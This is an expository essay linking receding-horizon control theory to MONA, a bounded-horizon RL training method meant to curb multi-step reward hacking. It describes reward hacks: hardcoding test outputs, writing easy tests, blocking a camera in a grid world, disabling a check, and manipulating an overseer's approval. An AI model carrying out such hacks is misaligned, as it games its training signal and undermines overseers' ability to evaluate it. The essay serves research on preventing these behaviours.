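# Receding-horizon control and terminal cost functions as a model for bounded-horizon training

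## Planning over a moving window, and training over one

Receding-horizon control, more often called model predictive control (MPC), runs a machine or an industrial process by repeated short-range planning. At each step, a computer plans the best actions over a limited stretch of the future, called the window, taking into account an estimate of the cost of everything after it. The computer carries out only the first action, then checks where the process has ended up and plans again. Refineries and chemical plants adopted the method in the 1970s, and according to *Teaching model predictive control*, it has spread over four decades to power systems, robotics and aerospace.

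Bounded-horizon training, a newer idea from AI safety research, has a similar structure. Developers who train an AI agent by trial and error normally credit each action with all the rewards that follow. In bounded-horizon training, they count only the rewards from the next few steps, plus an overseer's judgement of how well the action sets things up for later. The overseer may be a person, another AI model or a longer procedure for reaching a judgement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worked out the main example in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

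### States, rewards and values

A small example introduces the terms used in both fields. Suppose a workshop owns a machine whose *state* is either good or worn. Each day the owner chooses an *action*, which is either to run the machine or to service it. Running it earns 10 if it is good and 1 if it is worn, and leaves it worn in both cases. Servicing it costs 2 and puts it in good condition the next day. These daily amounts are *rewards*. Control engineers reverse the sign, call each amount a *stage cost*, and minimize the total instead of maximizing it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "run when good, service when worn".

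To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time, but this problem has no last day. *Discounting* keeps the sum finite by multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each day of delay. We set γ to one half, which is far steeper than anyone would use in practice but keeps the arithmetic short. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the discounted total that the policy will earn from there. The policy "run when good, service when worn" has a value of 12 from the good state and 4 from the worn one. Each value includes half of the other, since 12 is today's 10 plus half of 4, and 4 is today's −2 plus half of 12.

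These sums are an instance of the *Bellman equation*, which the best possible value function satisfies in every state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next state (if the next state is random, $V(s')$ becomes an average over the possibilities). The value of a state is the largest available sum of today's reward and tomorrow's discounted value. In the worn state, running the machine gives 1 plus half of 4, which is 3, while servicing it gives 4, so servicing is better. In the good state, running gives 12 and servicing gives 4, so running is better, and no policy does better than the one above.

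An owner who has the value function needs to look only one day ahead, because the function already accounts for all later rewards. An owner who lacks it and compares only today's rewards will see 1 for running and −2 for servicing, and will run a worn machine forever, for a total value of 2. Looking two days ahead fixes this, because servicing and then running comes to −2 plus half of 10, or 3, while running twice comes to 1.5. So a planner can choose better actions either by lengthening the window or by adding a good estimate of the value of everything after it, and MPC does both.

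### The control loop

In a standard textbook account, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a controller with a window of N steps goes through the following cycle:

1. Measure the current state of the process, or estimate it from sensor readings.
2. Using a model of the process, find the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted total cost, subject to any hard limits (a valve cannot open further than fully open).
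3. Apply the first action of that sequence and discard the rest.
4. At the next sampling instant, go back to step 1.

The total that the controller minimizes in step 2 is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(s_k,a_k)\;+\;V_f(s_N)$$

where $\ell$ is the stage cost and $V_f$ the *terminal cost*, a function of the state at the end of the window that estimates the cost of all that follows. Engineers often add the requirement that $s_N$ fall inside a *terminal region*, a set of end states on which they know the terminal cost to be valid. There is no discount factor in this standard form. The usual task is to bring the process to a target state and hold it there, and since the stage cost at the target is zero, the total can stay finite anyway.

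The controller carries out only the first action of each plan. With a window of twenty steps, it plans the other nineteen only to choose the first one well. Replanning matters because real processes drift away from what the model predicts. The process's behaviour while the loop is running, called its *closed-loop* behaviour, can differ from every plan the controller made along the way. This can happen even with a perfect model, because each new plan looks one step further into the future than the one before it.

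MPC plans over a finite window for computational reasons. Rawlings and colleagues treat the infinite-horizon solution as the one with the best closed-loop properties, and the window as a compromise. Planning over an infinite horizon means choosing infinitely many actions at once, usually with a cost function whose shape makes it hard to search for the optimum. Dynamic programming, the classical way of solving the Bellman equation, finds the right action for every state, but for most problems it becomes impractical once the state has more than a few variables. MPC needs much less computation because it solves the problem only for the current state.

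Rawlings and colleagues point out that the ideal terminal cost would be the value function of the infinite-horizon problem. The controller would then perform as well as one with unlimited foresight, and without disturbances the system would follow its plans exactly. But an engineer who had that function could derive the best controller directly from it and would not need MPC. In practice the terminal cost is an approximation, usually accurate only near the target.

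### From refineries to stability proofs

Receding-horizon control was described years before it was used. A. I. Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus laid out the cycle of measuring, computing, applying the first portion and repeating. Charlie Cutler, an engineer at Shell, wrote a doctoral proposal on the idea in 1969, now in print as Cutler (2025). Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory* recounts that the concept then stayed largely theoretical for years because computing power was lacking. According to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003), Shell had a first application running in 1973. Jacques Richalet's group in France described its software in 1976 and 1978, and Cutler and Ramaker presented Shell's in 1979 and 1980.

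Process engineers already had a theory of optimal control, developed by Rudolf Kalman and others in the early 1960s. Its infinite horizon gave it strong guarantees of stability, but it had little effect on refineries. Qin and Badgwell attribute this partly to the theory's general omission of constraints, since the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet. MPC builds the limits on temperatures, pressures and valves into the optimization, so the process can run close to them without crossing them. Richalet's group estimated the gain from one distillation column at $150,000 a year.

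Engineers who planned over a finite window gave up the guarantee of stability. Roughly, a process is stable if it settles at its target and stays there, so stability depends on behavior over an unlimited future. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, observe that a criterion covering a finite window is not designed to ensure stability. Users of the basic method had to adjust the window and the weights in the cost function until the controlled process was stable.

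Theorists closed the gap mainly between the late 1980s and 2000. An early remedy required every plan to end exactly at the target. Later versions let the plan end anywhere in a region around the target, provided the terminal cost had suitable properties. In Chen and Allgöwer's scheme, for example, the terminal cost is an upper bound on the cost of continuing forever under a simple backup controller, which never has to run. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert, 2000) reduced this literature to a short set of conditions that guarantee stability. The survey became the field's common reference point, and a set of lecture slides, *The Role of Theory in Control Practice* (2013), lists it as the most cited article ever published in the journal *Automatica*.

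### Training under an overseer

Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error. An agent, such as a program that plays Go or a language model that writes software, acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm changes the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Ordinary RL aims to maximise the quantity inside the brackets of the Bellman equation, which is the reward now plus the expected value of the next state. In effect, it passes credit backwards, so a reward on the last step strengthens the early actions that made it possible. An agent running the workshop's machine would learn to service it without being taught about maintenance, even though servicing brings an immediate loss of 2.

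For open-ended tasks, nobody knows how to write down a reward that matches what they want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *single-step reward hack* is one undesired action that receives a high reward, such as a chatbot telling users what they already believe. A *multi-step reward hack* is an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which are needed to earn that total, with no single one being enough.

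One of their test environments allows both multi-step and single-step hacks. A language model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, and its reward for the code depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. It could write tests that are correct but so easy that poor code passes. This is a multi-step hack, since the easy tests raise the reward only through the code that comes after them. Or it could write good tests and then submit code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs from a list. This hack happens entirely in the second step.

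Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacks could be much harder to catch, because there are more possible sequences than single actions and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, so a hack that nobody notices goes uncorrected. The paper uses the example of Move 37, a brilliant move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a strategy that keeps winning must be good even if it baffles people. But when the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

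MONA's answer is to stop passing credit backwards. In its one-step form, training aims at a policy that chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\big[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not appear. In the programming environment, the reward for passing the tests has no influence on how training adjusts the test-writing step, so training gives the model no reason to make the tests easy. (A variant counts the rewards of several steps before the approval takes over.)

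Such an agent can still act with the future in view, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. In the worn machine example, a one-step agent that considers only immediate reward prefers running (1) to servicing (−2). An overseer who understands machines can reverse the choice by giving servicing over 3 points more approval than running. The true difference in future prospects is 4 (½ × 12 − ½ × 4), so the agent will still choose correctly if the overseer's estimate is somewhat wrong.

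The overseer's approval has to be a forecast. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out and then scores the result, the approval brings later rewards back into training, and in the extreme case MONA becomes ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues trace this idea of approval to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents". Christiano imagined an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. When playing chess, such an agent makes the moves its overseer believes are good, which are not always good moves. MONA turns Christiano's proposal into a training objective that researchers can test.

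MONA's designers acknowledge its limitations. An agent that learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise will miss good strategies as well as bad ones, and would find something like AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. It can still learn single-step hacks, and it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving its actions. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and recommended closer monitoring first. They intended MONA for later systems whose misbehaviour people could no longer reliably detect.

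Approval in MONA plays the same role as the terminal cost in MPC, with a window of one step. But the reasons for keeping the window short are different. A control engineer generally trusts the stage cost and would use a longer window if the computer could handle it. The designers of MONA distrust the rewards and believe a longer window also gives the agent more room to hack them. Control theorists have proved many results about how long a window must be, how accurate a terminal cost must be, and what goes wrong when either falls short. How many of those results still hold when the window is used in training and the terminal cost is an overseer's opinion?

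## Writing both problems in the same form

A predictive controller's cost and MONA's training objective are both special cases of one expression. Let $s_0$ be the current state and N the number of steps whose rewards count directly. Both methods then look for actions that maximize

$$J_N=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{N}\,W(s_N)\Big]$$

Here $W$ is the *terminal estimate* of how much reward can still be obtained from the state at the end of the window, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. Setting γ to 1 and using the negated stage cost and negated terminal cost as $r$ and $W$, respectively, recovers the MPC objective.

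The previous section gave MONA's objective for a one-step window. For longer windows, Farquhar and colleagues introduce a setting M that moves training gradually from one-step MONA towards ordinary RL. At step $i$ the policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)\Big]+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})$$

This is again a sum of rewards over a limited stretch, followed by one term for everything later. The terms match up as follows.

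| Common form | MPC | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One sampling interval | One turn of dialogue, one web request or similar |
| State $s$ | Condition of the process, measured or estimated | The agent's situation, such as the text so far |
| Action $a$ | Settings of valves, motors and so on | The agent's output for that step |
| Window $N$ | Number of steps in the plan | $M+1$ in the formula above, $M$ in the paper's appendix |
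| Reward $r$ | Stage cost, sign reversed ($-\ell$) | Immediate reward $r^I$ |
| Terminal estimate $W(s_N)$ | Terminal cost, sign reversed ($-V_f$) | The overseer's approval at the end of the window |
| Discount γ | 1 in the standard form | Any value up to 1 |
| Requirement on $s_N$ | Often, that it lie in the terminal region | None |
| Result of the optimization | N actions for the current state | A policy for all states |

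MONA has no counterpart to the terminal region. Nothing in its objective keeps the agent in states that the overseer knows how to judge.

### Counting the steps

The sum in MONA's formula runs from step $i$ to step $i+M$ inclusive, so it has M + 1 rewards. In the paper's appendix on implementation, M is instead the number of rounds of *value iteration*, which starts from a guess at the value function and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to improve it. If the initial guess is zero, M rounds give the highest achievable total of M rewards. So M = 1 means two rewards in the formula and one in the appendix.

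An off-by-one difference matters most when the window is short. An agent gains from setting up the next step only if it gets credit for at least two rewards. From here on, N means the number of rewards counted. In the programming environment, where an episode has two steps, N = 1 is MONA and N = 2 is ordinary RL.

In one-step MONA, the overseer approves the current action, and Farquhar and colleagues model that approval in a theoretical appendix as the expected value of the state the action leads to. In the longer formula, the approval applies to the first action after the summed rewards. If approval kept its one-step meaning there, it would cover only what follows that action, and the total would omit the action's own reward.

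In the workshop example, suppose the window has one reward and the machine is worn. Servicing would score −2, plus ½ × 4 = 2 for the overseer's approval of running the machine the next day. The total is 0 because it leaves out the reward of 10 from that run. Running would score 1, plus ½ × 12 = 6 for the approval of servicing the next day, for a total of 7. The agent would therefore keep running a worn machine even though the overseer's estimates are all correct. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge everything from $s_N$ onwards, including the next reward, and $W(s_N)$ denotes that judgment here.

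The formula also leaves the approval undiscounted. This makes no difference when γ = 1, as in the appendix's value iteration. But with γ = 0.9 and a ten-step window, an overseer who reported $W(s_N)$ undiscounted would give what happens after the window almost three times its proper weight, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The overseer would need to discount $W(s_N)$ to the start of the window before reporting it.

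Finally, N counts steps, so someone has to decide how long a step is. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. In control, it ends at the next sampling instant. The controller does not measure the process between samples, so it cannot correct errors there, and MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping steps safely below the length at which an agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect within one. They think this could be a strong constraint for strongly superhuman systems, but do not know how strong.

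### Three ways to add approval

Suppose a developer has an overseer's estimate W for every state and wants to train over a window of several steps. There are three natural ways to bring the estimate in, and they are easy to confuse:

- *End-of-window approval* adds $\gamma^N W(s_N)$ once, after the last counted reward. This gives $J_N$.
- *Per-step approval* adds $\gamma W(s_{k+1})$ to every reward in the window.
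- *Difference approval* adds $\gamma W(s_{k+1})-W(s_k)$ to every reward in the window. This is the change in prospects that the action brought about.

With a one-step window, all three forms of approval lead to the same action. End-of-window and per-step approval are then the same expression, and difference approval only subtracts $W(s_0)$, which the agent's action doesn't affect. MONA's language-model experiments used one-step windows, so the choice of form did not affect them. They also gave the agent a single score per step, without separating reward from approval. Farquhar and colleagues regard the score for writing tests as a form of approval because tests serve the final goal only indirectly. Over a longer window, a developer would have to decide which part of the score is reward and which is approval.

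Difference approval turns out to be end-of-window approval in another form. Over three steps without discounting, the added terms are

$$[W(s_1)-W(s_0)]+[W(s_2)-W(s_1)]+[W(s_3)-W(s_2)]=W(s_3)-W(s_0)$$

Each judgement in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive. Mathematicians call this *telescoping*. It works for any window and any discount factor:

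$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{k}\big[\gamma W(s_{k+1})-W(s_k)\big]=\gamma^{N}W(s_N)-W(s_0)$$

The total under difference approval is therefore $J_N-W(s_0)$. The agent cannot change the state it is already in, so subtracting $W(s_0)$ leaves the ranking of its options untouched. (The γ inside the brackets is necessary. If γ is below 1, plain differences $W(s_{k+1})-W(s_k)$ leave a remainder at every state in the middle.)

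Under per-step approval, the approval terms don't cancel. Without discounting, the window's total includes $W(s_1)+W(s_2)+\dots+W(s_N)$. If the estimates are accurate, each $W(s_k)$ contains every reward from step $k$ onwards. The reward at step $k$ of the window then counts $k+1$ times, once directly and $k$ times through the approvals, and everything after the window counts $N$ times. A reward therefore gains weight as the agent delays it, like discounting in reverse.

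Camera Dropbox, the grid world in the MONA paper, gives a simple example. The agent moves around a small grid and pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1, each step costs 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. (The agent can also cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box, but that is not needed here.) Suppose the agent is one push away from finishing. Pushing earns 0.99 and ends the episode, so W is 0 afterwards. Assume that waiting costs 0.01 and leaves everything where it was, so an accurate overseer puts W at 0.99 for as long as the agent waits. Over a three-step window without discounting, the totals are:

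| Plan | End-of-window approval | Per-step approval | Difference approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push now | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Wait, then push | 0.98 | 1.97 | −0.01 |
| Wait twice, then push | 0.97 | 2.95 | −0.02 |
| Wait three times | 0.96 | 2.94 | −0.03 |

End-of-window and difference approval both favour pushing at once, and their totals differ by 0.99 in every row. Under per-step approval, pushing at once is the worst plan, and waiting twice before pushing is the best. A controller that carried out only the first action of this plan and then replanned would do even worse. After waiting once, it would face the same choice with three steps ahead, so it would wait again, and with no deadline it would never push the box in. Better judgement by the overseer would not help, because the estimates in this example are already perfect.

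Difference approval has a condition of its own, which is that the overseer's scores must really be differences in one function of the state. A person who rates how much each action helped may not score that way. Suppose an overseer in the grid world gives 0.1 for every step towards a box and nothing for a step away. The agent can then walk back and forth, and after paying for its steps it gains 0.08 on every round trip. With true differences and no discounting, the scores over any route that returns to its starting point add up to zero, so there is nothing to collect. (This problem, too, needs a window of at least two steps.)

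Telescoping also shows why the overseer's opinion matters in MONA. If the window covers the whole episode and W is 0 at the end, difference approval adds up to $-W(s_0)$, which is the same for every sequence of actions. The overseer's scores may then help the agent learn faster, but they do not change which policy is best. Difference approval affects the goal of training only when the window closes before the episode ends.

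### What the published descriptions imply

The MONA paper describes approval in ways that do not all fit the same construction. The formula with M adds approval once, at the end. But Farquhar and colleagues first define approval as an estimate of the *improvement* in future prospects, which is a difference. For the grid-world experiments, they describe adding approval to the reward and then running M rounds of value iteration, using a value function (plus random noise in some runs) as the approval. Read literally, that is per-step approval, the version that rewards waiting.

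The reported behaviour does not show which construction they used, because episodes last at most 50 steps and an agent that loitered until the deadline and then pushed in one box could still count as behaving as intended. The question does not arise for the runs with N = 1. For the longer windows, per-step approval would mean that the horizon setting changed both how many rewards the agent could plan for and how heavily it weighed the overseer's view of the future.

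Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced part of this work and extended it to approval that a model learns from data. Heath writes the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\text{Approval}(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big]$$

where $h$ is the window, our N. There is no separate environment reward and no extra term at the end. Whether this sum counts the future once or $h$ times depends on what each approval measures.

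In Heath's experiments with learned approval, one model predicts the probability that the agent will behave as intended and another predicts the probability that it will hack. The first probability minus the second replaces the reward. Both predictions are made at the same moment, so the differences do not telescope when summed over steps. An agent whose probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 collects 0.8 at every step, or 3.2 over four steps. Going by this description, the learned approval is per-step approval. Heath tried windows of one and four steps, so the concern applies only to the four-step runs.

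Heath's training code cuts recorded episodes into pieces no longer than the horizon. If the pieces do not overlap, the window shrinks within each piece. In a four-step piece, the first action gets credit for four rewards, the second for three, the third for two and the last for one, so the average window is two and a half steps. A receding-horizon controller gives every action the full window. The two schemes agree when N = 1, because every piece is then a single step.

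### A window compared with a discount factor

A discount factor also makes an agent less far-sighted. With no terminal estimate, γ = 0 and N = 1 are equivalent because both leave only the immediate reward. Between that extreme and ordinary RL, a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually and never quite to zero, while a window gives full weight to rewards inside it and none to those beyond it.

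A discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an undiscounted window of ten steps both give rewards a total weight of 10. In that sense, γ = 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps. However, the discount factor places 35% of the total weight on rewards after the first ten steps, and a reward 50 steps away still has a weight of about 0.005.

That remainder matters if a hack can earn a very large reward. Suppose a hack earns 1,000 after 50 steps and the honest alternative earns 5 immediately. The discounted value of the hack is about 5.15, so the agent prefers it. An agent with a ten-step window would get no credit for the hack, however large the reward. The developer could choose a steeper discount, but γ = 0.5 would reduce a reward only ten steps away to about a thousandth of its value, and the agent would learn little about any task of that length.

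Farquhar and colleagues favour the window because it gives nearby rewards a high weight and rules out any influence from rewards past the horizon. The exclusion is less strict for windows of two or more steps, because distant rewards can affect how the agent acts later in the window. The disadvantage is that the window cuts off abruptly. In a ten-step window, a reward nine steps away counts in full, but a reward ten steps away counts only if the overseer has allowed for it. The agent therefore depends on the overseer's terminal estimate for everything past the horizon, whereas a discounted objective needs no such estimate.

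### Differences that the shared form hides

An MPC controller uses its model to search for good actions while the process is running. Most RL training instead adjusts a policy beforehand, using samples of the agent's actions and rewards. Once training ends, the agent can run without the overseer and without solving an N-step problem before each action.

So N limits which rewards count in training, but not how far ahead the trained agent can think. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

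The value-iteration experiments in Camera Dropbox are closer to MPC than the language-model experiments are. Value iteration uses the exact rules of the grid, and the agent takes the first action of the best M-step plan from its current state. This is very nearly a receding-horizon controller, so results from control theory should apply to it more directly than to a language model that learns from samples.

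The terminal estimates also differ in what can change them. A terminal cost is a formula in the controller's software, and the controlled process cannot alter it. An overseer is part of the world the agent acts in, so the agent's actions may change the overseer's judgement as well as the outcome being judged.

The last difference is how much the designers trust the reward. Lengthening the window by one step replaces $W(s_N)$ in the objective with $r(s_N,a_N)+\gamma W(s_{N+1})$. In control, this replaces part of an estimate with a cost the engineer trusts, whereas in MONA it replaces part of the overseer's judgement with a reward that the agent may have learned to hack.

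## What a short window does when nothing stands in for the future

If the overseer doesn't judge the future, W is zero in every state and the agent works only for the rewards inside its window. Control engineers often run MPC this way, with neither a terminal cost nor a terminal region. One reason, according to *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011), is that a suitable terminal cost is hard to construct. How well the controller works then depends on the length of the window. The examples below use undiscounted costs instead of rewards, so lower totals are better.

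### A system that needs three steps

Suppose the state is a single number x, which ought to be zero but doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. It could be a backlog of defects that breeds new defects. The controller chooses a correction u, and the next state is

$$x^+=2x+u$$

Each step costs x² + u², which penalizes both the backlog and the effort of reducing it.

With a window of one step, the controller counts only today's x² + u². It cannot change today's x, so the cheapest choice is u = 0, and x doubles. To solve longer windows, write the lowest total cost over N steps as P_N x². The one-step window gives P₁ = 1. With one more step to plan, the controller minimizes

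$$x^2+u^2+P_N(2x+u)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2P_N x/(1 + P_N), and the next state is then 2x/(1 + P_N). Substituting this back gives the cost of the longer window:

$$P_{N+1}=1+\frac{4P_N}{1+P_N}$$

Engineers call this a Riccati recursion. It produces 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on, approaching 2 + √5, or about 4.236. Pannek and Worthmann use the matrix version for systems with several state variables. The last column of the table is the total cost of running the controller forever from x = 1.

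| Window N | Lowest cost in the window, P_N | Correction u | State multiplied by | Total cost of running forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Infinite |
| 2 | 3 | −x | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | 4 | −1.5x | 0.5 | 4.333 |
| 4 | 4.2 | −1.6x | 0.4 | 4.238 |
| Unlimited | 4.236 | −1.618x | 0.382 | 4.236 |

The two-step controller works at every step and never gets anywhere. It corrects just enough to hold x where it is, because it counts the benefit of a smaller x only once. One more step of foresight brings the total cost from infinity to within about 2% of the ideal, and further steps add almost nothing. (A good terminal cost would make even the one-step window work.)

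The three-step controller succeeds although each of its plans looks poor. Starting from x = 1, it plans for x to go to 0.5, stay there for one step, and return to 1. The last correction in any plan is zero because its benefit would come after the window, and the correction before it only holds x steady. The controller applies only the first correction, which halves x, and then plans again, so x actually goes through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

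This difference matters for training code that cuts episodes into separate pieces, as Heath's does. If an agent trained on three-step pieces could tell how far through a piece it was, it would carry out the whole plan each time, and x would be back at 1 at the end of every piece. With four-step pieces, x would fall to 0.4 over each piece, while a receding-horizon controller with the same window gets there in one step.

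### Work that pays off after the window

A second example is closer to a trained agent's situation. A software agent loses one minute at every step to a slow test suite. It can repair the suite at any step, losing three minutes in total on that step and none afterward.

Over a window of N steps, the agent loses N minutes if it leaves the suite alone and 3 if it repairs it immediately. Waiting first and repairing later in the window is always worse than repairing now. The agent therefore waits when N = 2, is indifferent when N = 3, and repairs the suite immediately when N = 4.

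The two-step agent never repairs the suite. After waiting, it is in the same state with the same two-step window, so it makes the same choice again. Each decision to wait saves one minute within the window, but over a 50-step episode the agent loses 50 minutes instead of 3. The short-sighted owner of the worn machine had the same problem.

Much useful work has this structure. Documenting code, checking a source before relying on it, and asking what the user meant all take effort now and bring their benefit later. An agent trained with a short window and no approval has no reason to learn them unless enough of the benefit arrives before the window closes. If a repair takes F minutes and removes a delay of one minute per step, the window must be longer than F steps for the repair to save time within it.

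The same arithmetic applies to reward hacks. Suppose the agent could spend three minutes disabling a check that adds one minute to each step. With N = 2 it would leave the check alone, for the same reason it left the test suite alone. So a short window prevents both the hack and the repair, and no choice of N can separate them when they take and save time on the same schedule. The overseer's estimate has to separate them, by giving credit for the repair and none for disabling the check.

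A short window can also leave an agent with no preference between moves. In Camera Dropbox without approval, an agent too far from the hole to score within its window gets the same 0.01 penalty for every move.

### A guarantee without a terminal cost

Control theorists have worked out how long a window must be to rule out such failures. Their main tool is an inequality from *relaxed dynamic programming*. Let V_N(x) be the lowest total cost over N steps from state x, let ℓ be the cost of the step the controller actually takes, and let x⁺ be the state that follows. The inequality is

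$$V_N(x)\;\ge\;V_N(x^+)+\alpha\,\ell(x,u)$$

with α between 0 and 1. With unlimited foresight, the Bellman equation makes this an equality with α = 1, since paying a cost of 5 now reduces the remaining cost by exactly 5. A controller with a finite window makes less progress than that, and α is the fraction of the ideal decrease that it is certain to achieve at every step.

If the inequality holds in every state for some α above 0, the controller's total cost is at most 1/α times the ideal infinite-horizon cost. Summing the inequality over all the steps of the closed loop makes the V_N terms telescope, which shows that α times the total cost is at most V_N at the starting state. That value is at most the ideal cost, because stage costs are never negative and a shorter window leaves some of them out. Braun, Pannek and Worthmann (2012), in *Predictive Control Algorithms*, give the example that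 α = 0.5 limits the controller to double the ideal cost. Under mild further conditions, a positive α also makes the process settle at its target.

The difficulty is that the window moves. Bellman's equation for a finite window says that V_N(x) equals ℓ plus V_{N−1}(x⁺), but after the step the controller again plans N steps ahead. The new plan includes one step that the old plan left out, and that step may be expensive. Rearranging gives an exact expression for α at a given state:

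$$\alpha=1-\frac{V_N(x^+)-V_{N-1}(x^+)}{\ell(x,u)}$$

The numerator is the cost that enters the window when it moves forward. In the doubling system with x = 1 and N = 2, the controller's first step has a cost of 2 and the new plan adds another 2, so α is 0 and the controller makes no progress. With N = 3, the first step has a cost of 3.25 and the new plan adds only 0.25, so α is 0.92. In the test-suite example with N = 2, the agent spends one minute waiting and another minute enters the end of its window, so α is again 0.

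In *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Grüne (2015) recalls that proving the inequality without extra constraints seemed out of reach until the mid-1990s. The early remedy was to make every plan end at the target, which works because the process can stay there for one more step without adding to the plan's cost.

### How long the window must be

The later theory needs only one number about the system. Let ℓ*(x) be the cheapest possible stage cost in state x, and suppose there is a number B such that

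$$V_N(x)\le B\,\ell^*(x)$$

for every state and every window length. B compares the whole cost of dealing with a situation to the cost of one step of leaving it alone. It is 3 for the test suite. For the doubling system ℓ* is x², so B is 4.236.

Under this assumption, the remaining cost falls along any optimal plan. The total cost from each step onwards is at most B times that step's own cost, so completing the step removes at least 1/B of the total. With B = 4.236, at most about 76% of the remaining cost is left after each step. A long enough plan must therefore pass through a low-cost state, and continuing from such a state adds little cost. The additional step that appears when the window moves therefore also adds little cost.

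Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, made this argument as sharp as possible. They treated the stage costs along the plan as unknowns, wrote down every inequality that B imposes on them, and solved for the worst combination. For a controller that replans at every step, the result is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{(B-1)^N}{B^{N-1}-(B-1)^{N-1}}$$

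which is positive when

$$N>2+\frac{\ln(B-1)}{\ln B-\ln(B-1)}$$

For large B, the required window grows like B ln B. It is 23 steps for B = 10 and 460 for B = 100.

For the doubling system, the right-hand side is 6.36, so the formula requires N = 7, although N = 3 is enough. At N = 7 it gives α = 0.20, which guarantees only that the controller's cost is at most five times the ideal. The actual seven-step controller is practically indistinguishable from the ideal one. Two earlier estimates that Grüne describes, from 2005 and from 2006–2008, are looser still and would require 14 and 11 steps here.

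Part of the gap comes from using one B for all window lengths. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2012), a shorter version of the work, allows a separate bound for each length. For the doubling system, the bounds are 3, 4 and 4.2 for windows of two, three and four steps, and so on for longer windows. Using these bounds reduces the required window from 7 steps to 6.

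The refined formula is exact in the test-suite example. It gives α = 0 for windows of two and three steps and α = 3/7 for four steps, which is where the agent's behaviour changes. For any whole-number repair cost F, α is likewise 0 up to N = F and positive at N = F + 1. Postponement is therefore a worst case for this theory, and the caution that looks excessive for the doubling system is necessary for a task that an agent can put off.

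Conversely, according to Grüne's lectures, whenever N is below the threshold for a given B, some system satisfies the bound with that B but still fails to settle under MPC. Proving that a shorter window is enough for a particular system therefore requires information about it beyond B.

### What makes a short window sufficient

That information can greatly shorten the required window. Braun and colleagues studied a model of an electrical generator, for which the general formula required a window of 2.6 time units. When they computed α directly at a grid of starting states, a window of 0.45 was enough. Pannek and Worthmann give an example with two state variables in which a window of three steps brings the state quickly to its target, even though the inequality fails from some starting points. These failures are temporary, because the inequality holds at every second step. With a window of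 four steps, it holds at every step from all the starting points they tried, while an earlier analysis had required five.

Applying several steps of each plan before replanning can also improve the estimate. If the controller carries out half of each plan, the required window grows only in proportion to B, and for B = 100 it drops from 460 steps to 138. Even with the better guarantee, the controller can behave worse. In the doubling system with N = 3, carrying out two steps of each plan takes x from 1 to 0.5 and leaves it there for a step, whereas replanning after every step would bring it down to 0.25.

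The effect of timing is more useful for training. Grüne and colleagues consider systems in which some policy keeps the stage cost after n steps within Cσⁿ times the lowest possible stage cost at the start. C is the *overshoot*, which measures how much costs must rise before they fall, and σ, a number below 1, is the rate at which they then shrink. If C = 1, costs start falling at once and α is at least 1 − σᴺ, which is positive for any window of two or more steps, even if costs fall slowly. If C is large, a short window may fail no matter how fast costs fall later.

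Both examples have a large overshoot. Repairing the test suite triples the cost for one step, then removes it. In the doubling system, the ideal first correction raises the stage cost to 3.6 times its minimum, and each step then costs 15% as much as the one before. The high initial cost makes these tasks hard for a short window, since the rest of the work is quick.

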